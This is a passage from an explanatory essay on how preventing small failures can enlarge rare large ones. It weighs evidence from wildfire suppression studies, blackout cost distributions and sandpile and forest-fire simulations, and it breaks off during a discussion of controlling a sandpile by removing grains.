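# How suppressing small failures can lead to larger ones in forests, floodplains, finance and automated systems

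## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Researchers in several fields have argued that preventing small failures can make rare large ones worse. The best-known version concerns forests, where crews who put out every fire leave fuel that those fires would have burned. Other versions concern levees that encourage people to build houses on floodplains, and long calm periods in financial markets, when firms take on more debt. Fuel, houses and debt are forms of accumulated fragility, which means anything that builds up while no large failure occurs and makes the next one worse.

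A version of this effect appears in a computer model of a power transmission network, described in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007). In the model, demand grows slowly and lines occasionally fail. When a line fails, its power shifts onto other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. After each blackout, the model slightly raises the capacity of the lines involved, as engineers would. The researchers then stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, to represent operators who had become better at handling minor trouble. Small blackouts became rarer, but fewer blackouts meant fewer upgrades while demand kept growing. Once the network had settled into its new balance, large blackouts were more common than before. Dobson and colleagues consider it an open question how close real grids are to such a balance.

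### Event sizes and heavy tails

Any test of the claim starts from a frequency-size distribution, which shows how often events of each size occur. The distribution for blackouts has a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but still common enough to account for most of the total damage. Many other quantities, such as adult height, lack this tail. No adult is ten times as tall as another, and the average height of a few hundred people is a good guide to the next few hundred.

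Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated what each blackout cost customers in the records of five US utilities, which cover between 6 and 17 years. At one utility, they counted a blackout as large if it cost an average of at least $2.40 per customer served. The worst in eleven years cost $3,523 per customer. The slope of the tail of that utility's cost distribution implies that raising the cost threshold tenfold makes blackouts above it only about five or six times rarer. Frequency therefore falls more slowly than cost rises, and the biggest blackouts account for most of the total cost. At four of the five utilities, a tenfold increase in the threshold makes blackouts between about five and ten times rarer. At the fifth, which is mostly urban, it makes them about thirty times rarer, so the largest blackouts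 there account for less of the total cost.

Records of blackouts on high-voltage grids in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China have similar tails, according to Dobson and colleagues. If components failed independently, blackout frequency would instead fall exponentially with size, and the risk from the largest blackouts would be negligible. The exact shape of the distribution is less certain in models than in the records. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* that some simulations produce very small and very large blackouts with little in between. They attribute the difference mainly to the layout of the network and the rules by which overloaded lines fail.

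Evidence that prevention has done harm would be a change in the tail of the distribution of failure sizes after suppression begins, together with an explanation for the change. A heavy tail alone is not proof, because the simulated grid had one before anyone suppressed its small outages.

### Five mechanisms, and two kinds of remedy

The explanations on offer fall into five groups.

- Fragility accumulates physically. A forest in which crews put out every fire gathers dead wood and undergrowth for a later fire to burn.
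- Exposure, meaning the people and property that a hazard would harm if it struck, grows behind protection. After new levees went up at the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh in 1964, many people moved in; in 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and the flood killed about 6,000, as *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* recounts.
- People take more risk when times are calm or when somebody else insures them. A bank that has seen no serious losses for ten years, or that expects a rescue, borrows more against the same capital.
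- The organization loses the signal it learns from. A utility that has no small blackouts gets fewer prompts to strengthen its lines.
- Suppression only filters out the mild events. Fire crews easily extinguish a low fire creeping along the ground and can do little against the fiercest ones, so the fires that remain are more severe on average.

Unlike the rest, the filter needs no accumulated fragility. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*, call it the suppression bias and distinguish it from the suppression paradox, in which putting out a fire today leaves fuel that makes later fires harder to put out. The bias appears as soon as crews start work, whereas the paradox takes years to develop. If the bias were the whole explanation, mild fires would be missing from the record, but no fire would burn more fiercely than it would have without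 the crews.

In practice, the mechanisms can occur together. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, mention investment managers who slowly add risk for the sake of profit and cut back only after a catastrophe. These managers take more risk in calm times, and they also miss the losses from which they would have learned caution. In power systems, near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can partly substitute for such losses. Dobson and colleagues note that utilities respond to near misses, though less strongly than to actual blackouts. A measure that prevents blackouts but leaves near misses visible should therefore reduce learning less than one that hides both.

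What a remedy has to do depends on which mechanism is at work. A blocking measure prevents failures without reducing the accumulated fragility behind them, as when firefighters put out a wildfire or a utility keeps overloaded lines in service without adding capacity. A draining measure reduces that fragility, as when foresters light a prescribed burn, a deliberate fire under conditions they can control, or a utility gives its lines more spare capacity. In the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico, managers have used prescribed fire and have also let some wildfires burn. The US Geological Survey reports from tree-ring records that the area burned there is back within its historical range. Because people had kept fire out of such forests for a century, returning to that range meant more burning, and anyone who treated more burned hectares as a worse result would have wrongly concluded that the approach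 had failed.

Blocking small failures is harmless when nothing builds up as a result. A guard on a circular saw, for example, prevents cut fingers without adding to the risk of later injuries. An argument against a blocking measure therefore has to identify what accumulates. Otherwise it rests only on the fact that the measure filters out small failures, which supports a weaker conclusion.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

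"Suppression makes large failures worse" can mean that large events make up a larger share of the damage, that they become worse or more frequent, or that total damage rises. To see how these differ, suppose that in an ordinary century a town suffers 100 small losses of 1 unit each and one large loss of 50, for a total of 150. The town then finds a way to prevent 90 of the small losses.

| Outcome over the century | Small losses | Large loss | Total | Large loss as share of total |
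|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 100 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| 90 small losses prevented, large loss unchanged | 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| 90 prevented, large loss grows to 120 | 10 | 120 | 130 | 92% |
| 90 prevented, large loss grows to 160 | 10 | 160 | 170 | 94% |

If the large loss stays the same, its share of the total rises from a third to five sixths. This would happen under any policy that reduced small losses by a larger proportion than large ones. If the large loss grows to 120, the town faces a much worse disaster than before, but its total losses over the century are still 20 units lower. The total exceeds the original 150 only when the large loss exceeds 140. In general, total damage rises when the extra damage from large events is greater than the small losses prevented. More frequent large losses can also raise the total. Three losses of 50 in the century, instead of one, would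 bring it to 160.

Published results often support one of these claims but not another. In simulations by Kreider and colleagues, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under the heaviest suppression, compared with 4% with no suppression, yet suppression reduced the total area burned. In the sandpile model that Noël and colleagues studied, where grains pile up and topple onto their neighbours, avoiding small slides made very large ones more likely but left the average size of a slide unchanged.

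The table treats a loss of 120 as exactly 120 times as bad as a loss of 1. But for a town that can repair one house a week, losing 120 houses at once may cost far more than losing 120 over a century. Dobson and colleagues allow that the cost of blackouts may likewise rise faster than their size. If costs do rise this way, prevention in the third row could already do more harm than good. The table also leaves out the cost of prevention.

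### Why the evidence is hard to get

Large events are rare, and the heavy tails in their sizes make them even harder to measure. Utilities report the minutes of interruption per customer each year, but a few storms can change this figure so much that utilities customarily exclude the worst days before comparing years. This makes the statistic steadier but removes the events in dispute. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, calculated how much data a utility would need to include them. For one utility in the northeastern United States, estimating the plain total of minutes lost in large events to within about 10% would take some 160,000 such events, if the tail continues along its present trend. At the utility's rate of about 134 a year, that is roughly 1,200 years of records.

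Their solution is to average the logarithms of the minutes lost, so that one enormous blackout doesn't dominate the result. 200 large events are then enough, or about a year and a half of data at the same utility. The method can detect fairly soon that large blackouts are becoming more frequent or that the tail is growing heavier, but it doesn't measure total damage, because taking logarithms reduces the weight of the biggest events. So the second claim can be tested within a few years where large events are as frequent as they are on local power networks, but the third may remain untestable. Even the second claim is hard to test for catastrophic floods and financial crises, which are far less frequent.

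Suitable comparisons are also hard to find. Ideally, one would compare a landscape where crews suppress fires with a similar one where they do not, and follow both over time. Kreider and colleagues found virtually no landscape of the second kind, since agencies put out some fires even in remote wilderness, so they used a simulation that exposes identical fires to different degrees of suppression. This isolates the effect of suppression, but the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how fires spread and which ones crews can stop. Comparing towns with and without levees is also difficult, because governments tend to build levees where floods are already frequent or where people already live, so the towns differed before any levees were built.

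Where there is no comparison area, researchers can use an earlier period instead. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013) fitted a model of Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, to years when firefighting was weak. They then compared its output with eleven years of stronger firefighting. In at least two of the three study areas, the model could reproduce the observed fires only when it included suppression. In simulations of future decades, strong suppression could offset much of the extra burning expected from a warmer climate. This is evidence against a blanket claim that suppression raises total damage, but the study covers only decades, and fuel can build up for longer. Because blocking small failures has immediate benefits and any costs come later, a short study will tend to favour it.

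Other causes also change between the start of suppression and a large failure. *New methods provide a 300–year perspective on modern area burned* (2026) attributes the growth of fires in the dry conifer forests of the western United States to the combined effects of climate change, more ignitions by people and fuel left by the exclusion of fire. A forest that burns badly after a century of suppression has usually also become hotter and drier. Towns behind levees may have grown because the whole region grew. Records from before suppression would help to separate these causes. Scientists can reconstruct some of these records from fire scars in tree rings, but until recently they had seldom checked such reconstructions against modern fires of known extent.

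Because large events are rare, researchers can measure the accumulated fragility directly instead of waiting for a disaster. A forester can weigh the fuel on a hectare, a planner can count the houses behind a levee, and a grid operator can track how close the lines run to their limits. If these measures rise, researchers must also show that prevention caused the increase and that the increase will make the next large failure worse. Where suppression only filters out mild events and no fragility builds up, the sizes of the events are the only evidence.

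## Wildfire suppression and the shift to severe fires

Suppressing wildfires makes forests more fragile by letting fuel build up. This matters most in the dry conifer forests of western North America, where ponderosa pine grows alone or mixed with trees such as Douglas-fir. Until the late nineteenth century many of these forests burned every few years. Lightning started some of the fires and Indigenous people lit others. Most were surface fires, which move along the ground through grass and fallen needles. They burned up dead wood and killed many young trees, but the old pines survived because they have thick bark and their lowest branches are well above the flames. That left wide gaps between the trees, where grass grew in the sunlight and carried the next surface fire.

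The cycle broke down after the railroad reached New Mexico in 1879 and ranchers brought in millions of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that surface fires needed to spread. Colonization also ended most Indigenous burning, and government crews later put out the fires that lightning still started. Young trees that a surface fire would have killed filled the gaps, and dead wood piled up beneath them. Meanwhile, loggers removed many of the large, fire-resistant trees. In a forest like this, flames can climb from the ground through the small trees into the treetops, where they usually kill the old pines as well. Ecologists call a fire high-severity if it kills most or all of the trees.

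Researchers use the term fire exclusion for the combined effect of grazing, lost Indigenous burning and firefighting. Fire exclusion began before suppression became federal policy. In the Jemez Mountains of northern New Mexico, the last widespread surface fires burned in 1899, and the federal government adopted suppression only after the fires of 1910. Suppression then kept fire out for most of a century, but some of the fuel would have built up even without firefighting.

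### Five centuries of fire in the Jemez Mountains

A surface fire that wounds a tree without killing it leaves a scar, which researchers can date to the year from the tree's growth rings. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,240 scarred trees from 110 sites across about 240,000 hectares of forest in the Jemez Mountains. It counts a fire as large if the fire left scars at 10% or more of the sites. Between 1508 and 1899 there were 102 large fires, with a median gap of about three years and a longest gap of twelve. The next large fire came 78 years later, in 1977. At the old rate, the mountains would have had about 20 large fire years in that time.

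Since 1995, 29 fires have burned more than 100,000 hectares there, about a third of it more than once. About 61,000 hectares, a quarter of the landscape, burned at high severity. Losses were worst inside the perimeter of the 2011 Las Conchas fire, where repeated fires since 1995 have removed 71% of the dry-conifer forest.

Wion and colleagues tested whether fires like these could have happened before. They reasoned that a site with a long series of scars cannot have burned at high severity during that time, because the trees would have died. They generated 1,000 random maps of high-severity patches, tuned to match modern patches in number and size, and kept the 606 maps whose total area was close to what has burned since 1995. They laid these maps over the scar sites for successive 30-year windows between 1500 and 1950, using only the sites that had a record at the time. If such fires had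 been possible in the past, at least some of the maps should have missed every site, but none did. On average, the simulated fires destroyed 38% of the sites within a single window, compared with the 32% destroyed by real fires since 1995.

The 110 sites may have escaped severe fire more often than the rest of the forest, because researchers can sample old scarred trees only where the trees or their remains have lasted. A slope where fire killed everything in 1600 is less likely to be included. Other evidence limits how much severe fire the sample could have missed. Shrubs often take over where severe fire removes the pines, and the largest shrub patch known in the Jemez from before 1995 covers 368 hectares. The Las Conchas perimeter alone has lost about 43,500 hectares of forest.

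The size of a burned patch matters because these conifers return by seed. Most of the seeds are heavy and seldom travel more than 100 metres from a living tree, so the middle of a large patch receives few of them, and shrubs that resprout from their roots establish first. Wion and colleagues expect most such land to remain unforested for longer than a human lifetime. They project that if severe fires continue at the rate of the past 30 years, about half of the modern dry-conifer forest will remain in 2055, and a quarter of the forest of 1995 will remain in 2115. The projection does not model how the climate or the remaining fuel will change.

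The Jemez record is therefore evidence that severe fires have become larger and more frequent, which is a stronger finding than a rise in their share of all fires.

### What suppression does without any extra fuel

Suppression can raise that share on its own. Kreider and colleagues isolated the suppression bias in a simulation. Each run began with 1,000 ignitions, each with its own date, wind and moisture. The model burned every fire five times, once with no suppression and once under each of four suppression rules. Under the strictest rule, crews reached the fire after an hour. If it escaped them, they kept fighting it, with less success as the flames became more intense.

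Under maximum suppression, the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression, compared with 4% under no suppression. This gap is partly due to the model's simplified forest, which has no rivers, roads or old burns to stop a fire. Unsuppressed fires therefore spread for as long as the weather allows, and many become large. The 91% is easier to compare with real fires. In the United States, 1% of fires have accounted for about 98% of the area burned.

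In the simulation, suppression reduces the total area burned but raises the fraction that burns at high severity. The area burned at high severity cannot rise, because the crews in the model can only shorten the distance that a fire spreads. A real forest could do worse, because the model treats every fire separately and so leaves out the extra fuel that causes the suppression paradox. Kreider and colleagues think that their results may understate the full effect of suppression for this reason.

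Suppression also made burned area grow faster as the simulated climate dried. The yearly burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years without suppression. Crews can keep burned area very low while fires are easy to fight, but they become less able to do so as more fires grow too intense to stop. A steep rise in burned area may therefore partly reflect how low suppression had kept it at first.

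### Less fire than before 1880

Despite the recent increase, many North American forests still burn far less often than they once did. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared the fires of 1984 to 2022 with the record before 1880 at 1,851 fire-scar sites in the United States and Canada. The sites burned 989 times in those 39 years, 23% of the 4,346 times expected at the historical rate. In 2020, the most widespread fire year of the modern period, 6% of the sites burned, which was the average for a year before 1880. In 1748, 29% burned.

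The shortfall varied by region. Sites in the forested mountains of the northwest burned at 19% of the old rate, while those in the taiga of the far north burned more often than expected. Parks and colleagues attribute the shortfall to aggressive suppression, the disruption of traditional burning and the conversion of forest to farmland and other uses. They warn against treating the shortfall as a measure of harm, since high-severity fire makes up a growing proportion of the burning in many western forests.

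Fire exclusion in the dry forests has thus coincided with fewer burned hectares but more dead old trees. Whether it has succeeded depends on whether damage is measured by burned area or by the loss of old pines. Neither measure covers homes, smoke, water supplies or human lives, and none of these studies adds them up over a century, so it is unclear whether total damage has risen.

### Shrubland and Yellowstone

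Much of the wild land in southern California is chaparral, a dense shrubland in which fire normally burns off everything above ground. Chaparral never had the light surface fires that thinned the pine forests, so suppression could not have interrupted them. Researchers nonetheless began applying the fuel-buildup explanation to chaparral in the early 1970s. The evidence most often cited was a nine-year satellite comparison with Baja California in Mexico, where fire suppression was weaker. In that comparison, fires of 5,000 to 10,000 hectares were slightly more common on the American side.

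Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, checked this explanation against the records of nine California counties since 1910. If suppression had let fuel build up, fires should have become fewer and larger, but the number of fires per decade rose, and no county showed a significant fall in burned area or a rise in average fire size. A fire had also burned 24,000 hectares in Los Angeles County in 1878, so very large fires were not new. The records give dates and areas but no direct measure of intensity, so the conclusion that fires have not become more intense rests on indirect evidence, such as an unchanged fire season and shorter intervals between fires.

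Large fires did not require old brush. Keeley and colleagues examined every fire of more than 5,000 hectares over 30 years in the Santa Monica Mountains near Los Angeles. Brush aged 11 to 20 years made up 38% of what these fires burned, more than double the share of older brush. Hot autumn winds there can exceed 100 kilometres an hour and drive flames through young and old shrubs alike.

Fire crews had never managed to keep fire out of this landscape. A growing population started more fires, and suppression helped to offset the increase. Without suppression, the shrubs might burn so often that non-native grasses would replace them, as has already happened in some places. Losses have grown mainly because houses have spread into the hills, and less because of fuel.

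In *Historic fire regime in southern California shrublands*, Keeley and Fotheringham (2001) re-examined the comparison with Mexico and could not conclusively attribute the differences to suppression. Supporters of the older view still argue that frequent small fires once left a patchwork of young and old brush, and that the young patches stopped large fires. Keeley (2009) describes this argument and disputes it. The Palisades fire of January 2025 burned in the Santa Monica Mountains under strong, dry winds, as one would expect from Keeley's explanation, but a single fire cannot show what a different patchwork would have done.

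Yellowstone National Park, mostly in Wyoming, is an exception for another reason. In 1988, during the driest summer on the park's record, fires burned about 570,000 hectares in and around it, and many people blamed a century of suppression. Romme and Despain (1989) used park files and tree rings to compare these fires with those of the previous 350 years. Large, severe fires had burned the same plateau in the early 1700s and mid-1800s, long before suppression began.

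Fuel accumulates over centuries in Yellowstone's high forests of lodgepole pine. Romme's earlier *Fire and Landscape Diversity in Subalpine Forests of Yellowstone National Park* found that a stand usually must be 300 to 400 years old to support a fire in the treetops. According to the National Park Service, the two researchers determined that 80% of the park's forest fires occur in stands more than 250 years old.

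Suppression had too little time to make much difference to such a long cycle. Yellowstone fought fires from its establishment in 1872 until 1971, but *The Fires and Fire Policy* (1989) notes that the effort was not consistently effective until firefighters had aircraft, after the Second World War, so effective suppression lasted less than thirty years. Romme and Despain later published their conclusions in *Scientific American*. According to the Los Angeles Times article *The Nature of Yellowstone's Fire*, they rejected fuel build-up from suppression as a reason for the extent of the fires and described them as a more or less natural event that might occur every 200 to 300 years.

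The forest also recovered in a way that the Jemez pines have not. Many lodgepole pines carry cones that stay closed until the heat of a fire opens them, so the burned trees supplied the seed for the next generation. Many burned stands soon had at least as many young trees as they'd had trees before the fire.

### The dispute over giant sequoias

The history of the giant sequoia groves in California's Sierra Nevada looks more like that of the Jemez. Fires, most of them light, used to burn there at least every few decades, but then hardly any burned for a century. Since 2015, and especially in 2020 and 2021, large wildfires have killed many of the trees. Land managers concluded that a century of accumulated fuel had made these fires unusually severe. Supporters of a bill proposed in Congress use the same reasoning to justify setting aside key environmental laws to allow logging in all the groves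 on federal land.

In *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*, Hanson (2026) disputes the managers' conclusion. Hanson, who works at the Earth Island Institute, an environmental organization, and opposes the logging, calculates that 16.9% of the groves' 10,360 hectares burned at high severity between 1910 and 2024. At that rate, severe fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves. Estimates for the period before suppression range from 232 to 473 years, which would mean that severe fire was more common then.

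Hanson's calculation, however, averages a recent burst of fire over 115 years. He has severity data only from 2012 onward and assumes that 8% of the area burned before then burned severely. All the fires since 1910 covered 82% of the grove area, so the earlier ones can account for at most 7 of the 17 percentage points. At least 10% of the grove area must therefore have burned severely in the 13 years from 2012 to 2024, a faster rate than any of the historical estimates. Such a short period exaggerates the long-run rate because it includes those two bad years. Still, severe fire can be well above its historical average in the last decade even if it is below that average over the century.

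Hanson also examined a single fire, the KNP Complex of 2021. The groves it crossed make a useful comparison because they burned in the same season but had been building up fuel for different lengths of time. He sorted the burned land into eight classes by years since the previous fire and found no significant correlation between that interval and the percentage that burned at high severity.

But with only eight data points, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also gives a class of 65 hectares the same weight as one of 567. When his figures are weighted by area, about 12% of the land that had last burned up to 20 years earlier burned at high severity, compared with about 25% of the land that had gone longer without fire. Terrain or the weather on particular days could explain the difference. Even so, the data fit the managers' explanation better than the correlation test suggests.

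Researchers also disagree about how severely the groves burned before 1900. Stephenson, Soderberg and colleagues, answering earlier work by Hanson in 2024, pointed to the number of very large sequoias in one grove as a sign that no large patch had burned severely there for at least 1,000 years. Hanson replies that they misread old trunk measurements and that trees of that size may be only 400 to 600 years old. He also cites nineteenth-century government surveys that recorded severely burned patches of dozens or hundreds of hectares in similar forests nearby.

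### Separating fuel from climate

Fuel and warming have increased together, so their effects are hard to tell apart in the field. Kreider and colleagues could vary one in their model while holding the other constant. A century of drying, a century of fuel build-up and maximum suppression each raised average severity by about the same amount, and suppression did so without any change in fuel or dryness. This similarity depends on the rates they assumed for drying, which came from a high-emissions climate scenario, and for fuel build-up, which came from another model. They also never raised fuel and dryness together, although both have increased in many real forests.

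In the Jemez record, the climate varied a good deal between 1508 and 1899, yet frequent surface fires continued throughout. Past droughts evidently did not produce severe patches of modern size while the forest was open. Wion and colleagues therefore treat the changed forest structure and fuel as primary drivers of today's severe fires, with this century's megadrought as background. Their simulation shows that modern fires differ from earlier ones, but not how much of the difference comes from fuel and how much from warming.

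Regional differences are also evidence against a single cause. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) collected studies that found that the severely burned area was increasing in the southern Rockies and in the mountains of Arizona and New Mexico, but not in the northern Rockies, the Pacific Northwest or Yosemite National Park. Those studies predate the large fires of 2020 and 2021. Hanson adds that a dense forest can be cooler, moister and less windy than an open one, which would counteract the effect of its extra fuel.

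Fuel probably matters most in dry pine forests, where it determines whether flames stay on the ground. In chaparral, strong winds can outweigh differences in fuel, and on the Yellowstone plateau, large fires have depended mainly on drought.

### Federal policy since 1910

National suppression policy began as a response to the fires of 1910. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* recounts that wind-driven fires burned about 1.2 million hectares in Idaho and Montana in two days that year, and that aggressive suppression followed. The fire historian Stephen Pyne describes the forester Elers Koch as despairing that the Forest Service had suffered a rout. But Gus Silcox argued that suppression could work with more resources and better public support, and most of the service agreed with him. Silcox was its chief in 1935 when it adopted the "10 a.m. policy", which required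 crews to have every fire under control by 10 a.m. on the morning after it was reported.

The rule lasted until the 1970s. By then ecologists saw fire as part of how many forests work, and some agencies had begun to light prescribed burns. In 1972 Yellowstone set aside 15% of its area where natural fires could burn, and by the end of the decade about a dozen national parks let some fires burn. Elsewhere, agencies still normally put fires out. According to long-term US figures, crews contain 97 to 99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares.

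In April 2026 the federal government returned to full suppression, under which crews try to put out every wildfire as quickly as they can. This policy is easy to justify near houses, because a mild fire can turn dangerous when the wind changes, and a manager who let it burn will have to answer for the result. Smoke from fires left to burn also harms people's health. In chaparral, where people already start too many fires, research by Keeley and colleagues supports putting them out.

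The objections are strongest in dry conifer forest. Kreider and colleagues propose "progressive suppression", in which crews let low-intensity fire spread and concentrate on the intense parts. This is close to the reverse of current practice. In the simulation, it reduced the proportion burned at high severity by about 15 to 17% compared with no suppression. They concede that it will not always be practical or safe, and that there will be fewer opportunities to use it as the climate dries and more people build in flammable places. They found that even moving from maximum to moderate suppression would reduce the bias considerably. Parks and colleagues accept that aggressive suppression might be justified, particularly in extreme weather, if the area burned in recent fire years was unprecedented. It was not at most of their sites, so they think managers can worry less about burned area and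 more about severity.

A single fire season is not enough to settle the argument about full suppression. Burned area varies enormously from year to year with the weather, while fuel builds up slowly. Kreider and colleagues assume that the load of dead branches a few centimetres thick grows each year by about 0.3% of the average load in their model. At that rate, any harm from extra fuel would take decades to appear.

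## Sandpile and forest-fire models

A real forest can take decades to respond to a change in firefighting, but a computer can simulate thousands of fires in a simple model forest and record them all. The best-known models of this kind simulate a grid of trees and a pile of sand. In both, load builds up slowly and is released in sudden cascades, so researchers can prevent some of the small cascades and see what happens to the large ones.

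### The sandpile and self-organized criticality

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the sandpile model in 1987. Grains fall one at a time into random boxes on a square grid. A box that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of the four boxes next to it. If one of those now holds four grains, it topples too, and so on until every box holds three or fewer. Grains that topple over the edge of the grid disappear. The next grain falls only after the cascade has ended.

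If the grid starts empty, most grains at first stay where they fall, and the load rises. As the boxes fill up, cascades travel farther and carry more grains over the edge, until on average one grain leaves for each grain that arrives. If the grid starts overfull, large cascades bring the load down to the same level. At that level, a new grain may do nothing, topple a few boxes or start a cascade that crosses the whole grid, even though all the grains are identical.

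Bak and his co-authors named this tendency self-organized criticality. A system is critical when it is at the boundary between a state in which cascades soon die out and one in which they can spread without limit. Many systems reach this boundary only if someone sets a temperature or density to exactly the right value, but the sandpile reaches it without tuning. Its cascade sizes follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which every tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor, about ten for the sandpile.

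### Rarer matches, larger fires

The standard forest-fire model, which Drossel and Schwabl published in 1992, also uses a square grid. At most steps, the computer picks a random site and plants a tree there if the site is empty. Occasionally it drops a match on a random site instead. If the match lands on a tree, that tree burns, along with every tree connected to it through a chain of neighbours.

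In *Forest fires*, Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998) found that the sizes of recorded fires followed a power law over many orders of magnitude, and that a model of this type behaved similarly. They therefore proposed using the numbers of small and medium fires to estimate the risk of large ones, as seismologists routinely do for earthquakes.

Whether this works in the model depends on how often matches fall. *Log-periodic behavior in a forest-fire model* (Malamud, Morein and Turcotte, 2005) varied the interval between matches on a grid of 16,384 sites. With a match every 125 steps, trees burned before they could form large clusters, and fires of more than about 800 trees were rarer than the power law predicts. With a match every 2,000 steps, clusters had time to spread across the whole grid, and fires of more than about 2,000 trees were more common than predicted, so estimating the largest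 fires from the small ones would have understated the risk.

With a match every 20,000 steps, large fires dominated, and their sizes bunched around 11,400, 14,975, 15,970 and 16,260 trees because of the timing of the matches. After a fire clears the grid, 20,000 planting attempts fill about 70% of it. The next match therefore has roughly a 70% chance of hitting a tree and starting a fire that burns about 11,400 trees. If it misses, the forest grows for another 20,000 steps, and the next fire burns about 15,000 trees. Each further miss allows a slightly larger fire, until almost every site burns at once.

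In this model, a fire that crews put out immediately is equivalent to a match that never fell, so making matches rarer represents crews putting out a random share of all fires. When matches are rarer, the largest fires get larger, but fewer trees burn in total. In the long run, as many trees burn as the computer plants, and it can plant only on empty sites. Rarer matches leave the forest fuller, so fewer trees are planted and fewer burn.

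### Why the total stays fixed in a sandpile

Total damage behaves differently in the sandpile that Noël and colleagues studied, where grains keep arriving at the same rate however full the pile is. They replaced the grid with a random network in which every node has three neighbours. A node can hold two grains, and a third makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbour. The network has no boundary for grains to fall off, so each grain has a small probability ε of disappearing whenever it moves.

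A controller tries to manage the cascades but can only influence where each new grain lands, and cannot change the network or ε. A grain starts a cascade if it lands on a full node and otherwise stays where it landed. Steering grains away from full nodes represents putting out every fire or preventing every blackout. Steering grains towards them is like setting off small snow avalanches on purpose.

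Once the network has settled into a steady state, grains must leave as fast as they arrive. One grain arrives at each step. Let s be the average number of topplings per step, counting a step without a cascade as zero. Each toppling sends out 3 grains, and each of these disappears with probability ε, so the network loses 3εs grains per step on average. Setting the loss equal to the gain produces

3εs = 1, or s = 1/(3ε).

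With ε = 0.05, s is about 6.7. The equation has no term for the controller's choice, so the controller cannot change this average. Over 100 steps, about 667 topplings occur under any policy.

The controller does determine how these topplings are divided among cascades. If 5% of the grains start a cascade, 100 steps produce five cascades, and the 667 topplings average about 133 per cascade. If 99% of the grains start one, there are 99 cascades, averaging about 6.7 topplings each.

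| Grains that start a cascade | Cascades in 100 steps | Topplings per cascade | Topplings in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 133 | 667 |
| 99% | 99 | 6.7 | 667 |

The cascades become larger because a full node's neighbours are more likely to be full too. According to the equations of Noël and colleagues, when 99% of grains start a cascade, each toppling causes about 0.79 further topplings on average as the cascade spreads, so cascades soon fade. When only 5% do, the average is about 0.99. At exactly 1, the network would be critical, and a cascade could grow to any size. A controller who avoids cascades therefore pushes the network towards criticality, even if it would otherwise have stayed well short of that point. Simulations on a network of a million nodes showed the same heavier tail.

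### The best rate of cascades

If the harm from a cascade were proportional to its size, avoiding cascades would always be the better policy. The total number of topplings would be the same either way, and a step without a cascade usually has some value. For example, a grid operator sells power on an uneventful day, and an investor collects a return. Noël and colleagues assign each step without a cascade a benefit of 1.

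They then assume that large cascades cost disproportionately more, and they test two versions of this. In the first, each toppling costs a small amount until the cascade reaches a tipping point, after which each costs much more. This could represent a utility that handles minor faults with its own crews but needs outside help in a disaster. In the second, the cost rises smoothly as a power of the cascade's size. If the cost is 0.005 times the size to the power 1.5, a cascade of 100 topplings costs 5 and a cascade of 10,000 costs 5,000.

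Under either assumption, the best policy can lie between the extremes. Triggering cascades all the time causes many small ones and sacrifices the benefit of quiet steps, while nearly always avoiding them keeps that benefit but eventually leads to an enormous cascade. In two examples with ε = 0.05, the lowest-cost policy was to start a cascade at about 38% of steps with a tipping point at 1,000 topplings, and at about 24% of steps when costs rose as the size to the power 1.3. These percentages don't apply to a real power grid, because they follow from the chosen costs. The best rate rises when large cascades are more costly, and it rises faster when grains disappear less easily.

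This control is limited because the controller can start at most one cascade per step. A system that sheds load slowly and is badly damaged by large cascades will therefore suffer heavy losses under any policy. Controlling where grains land also gets harder the longer a policy is in force, because prolonged avoidance leaves so many full nodes that new grains are hard to keep away from them, while prolonged triggering leaves few full nodes to target.

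Knowing where to trigger a cascade matters a great deal. In *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, Cajueiro and Andrade (2013) used a sandpile in which grains move only downhill and a site topples when it holds two. A controller protects one region. When a grain is likely to land there, the controller uses a copy of the region to test what would happen if the grain landed at each site. If a grain at some site would topple about four or more others, the controller empties that site first by pushing its grain downhill.

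Targeted triggering greatly reduced the number of very large cascades, as well as their share of all cascades. The controller intervened 0.32 times per step. Raising the threshold from four topplings to eight reduced this to 0.12, but more large cascades occurred. When the controller instead emptied full sites at random, the number of large cascades fell only slightly, so targeted triggering depends on a good map of where the load is. The test copy was imperfect because it left out cascades that entered the region from outside.

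### Taking load away without a cascade

The total in the model of Noël and colleagues stays fixed as long as load arrives at a constant rate and leaves only through cascades. The forest-fire model does not meet the first condition, because a full forest has less room for new trees. The second condition fails in any system where load can leave without a cascade. If the controller could remove r grains per step directly, the balance would become 3εs = 1 − r, where s is the average number of topplings per step. Removing one grain every four steps would lower s from 6.7 to 5.

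*Controlling Avalanche Sizes in the Abelian Sandpile Model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) studies control by draining the pile. Before each new grain falls, the controller may remove one grain from the pile and incur a fixed penalty. The controller aims to minimize the long-run average of the topplings plus the removal penalties.

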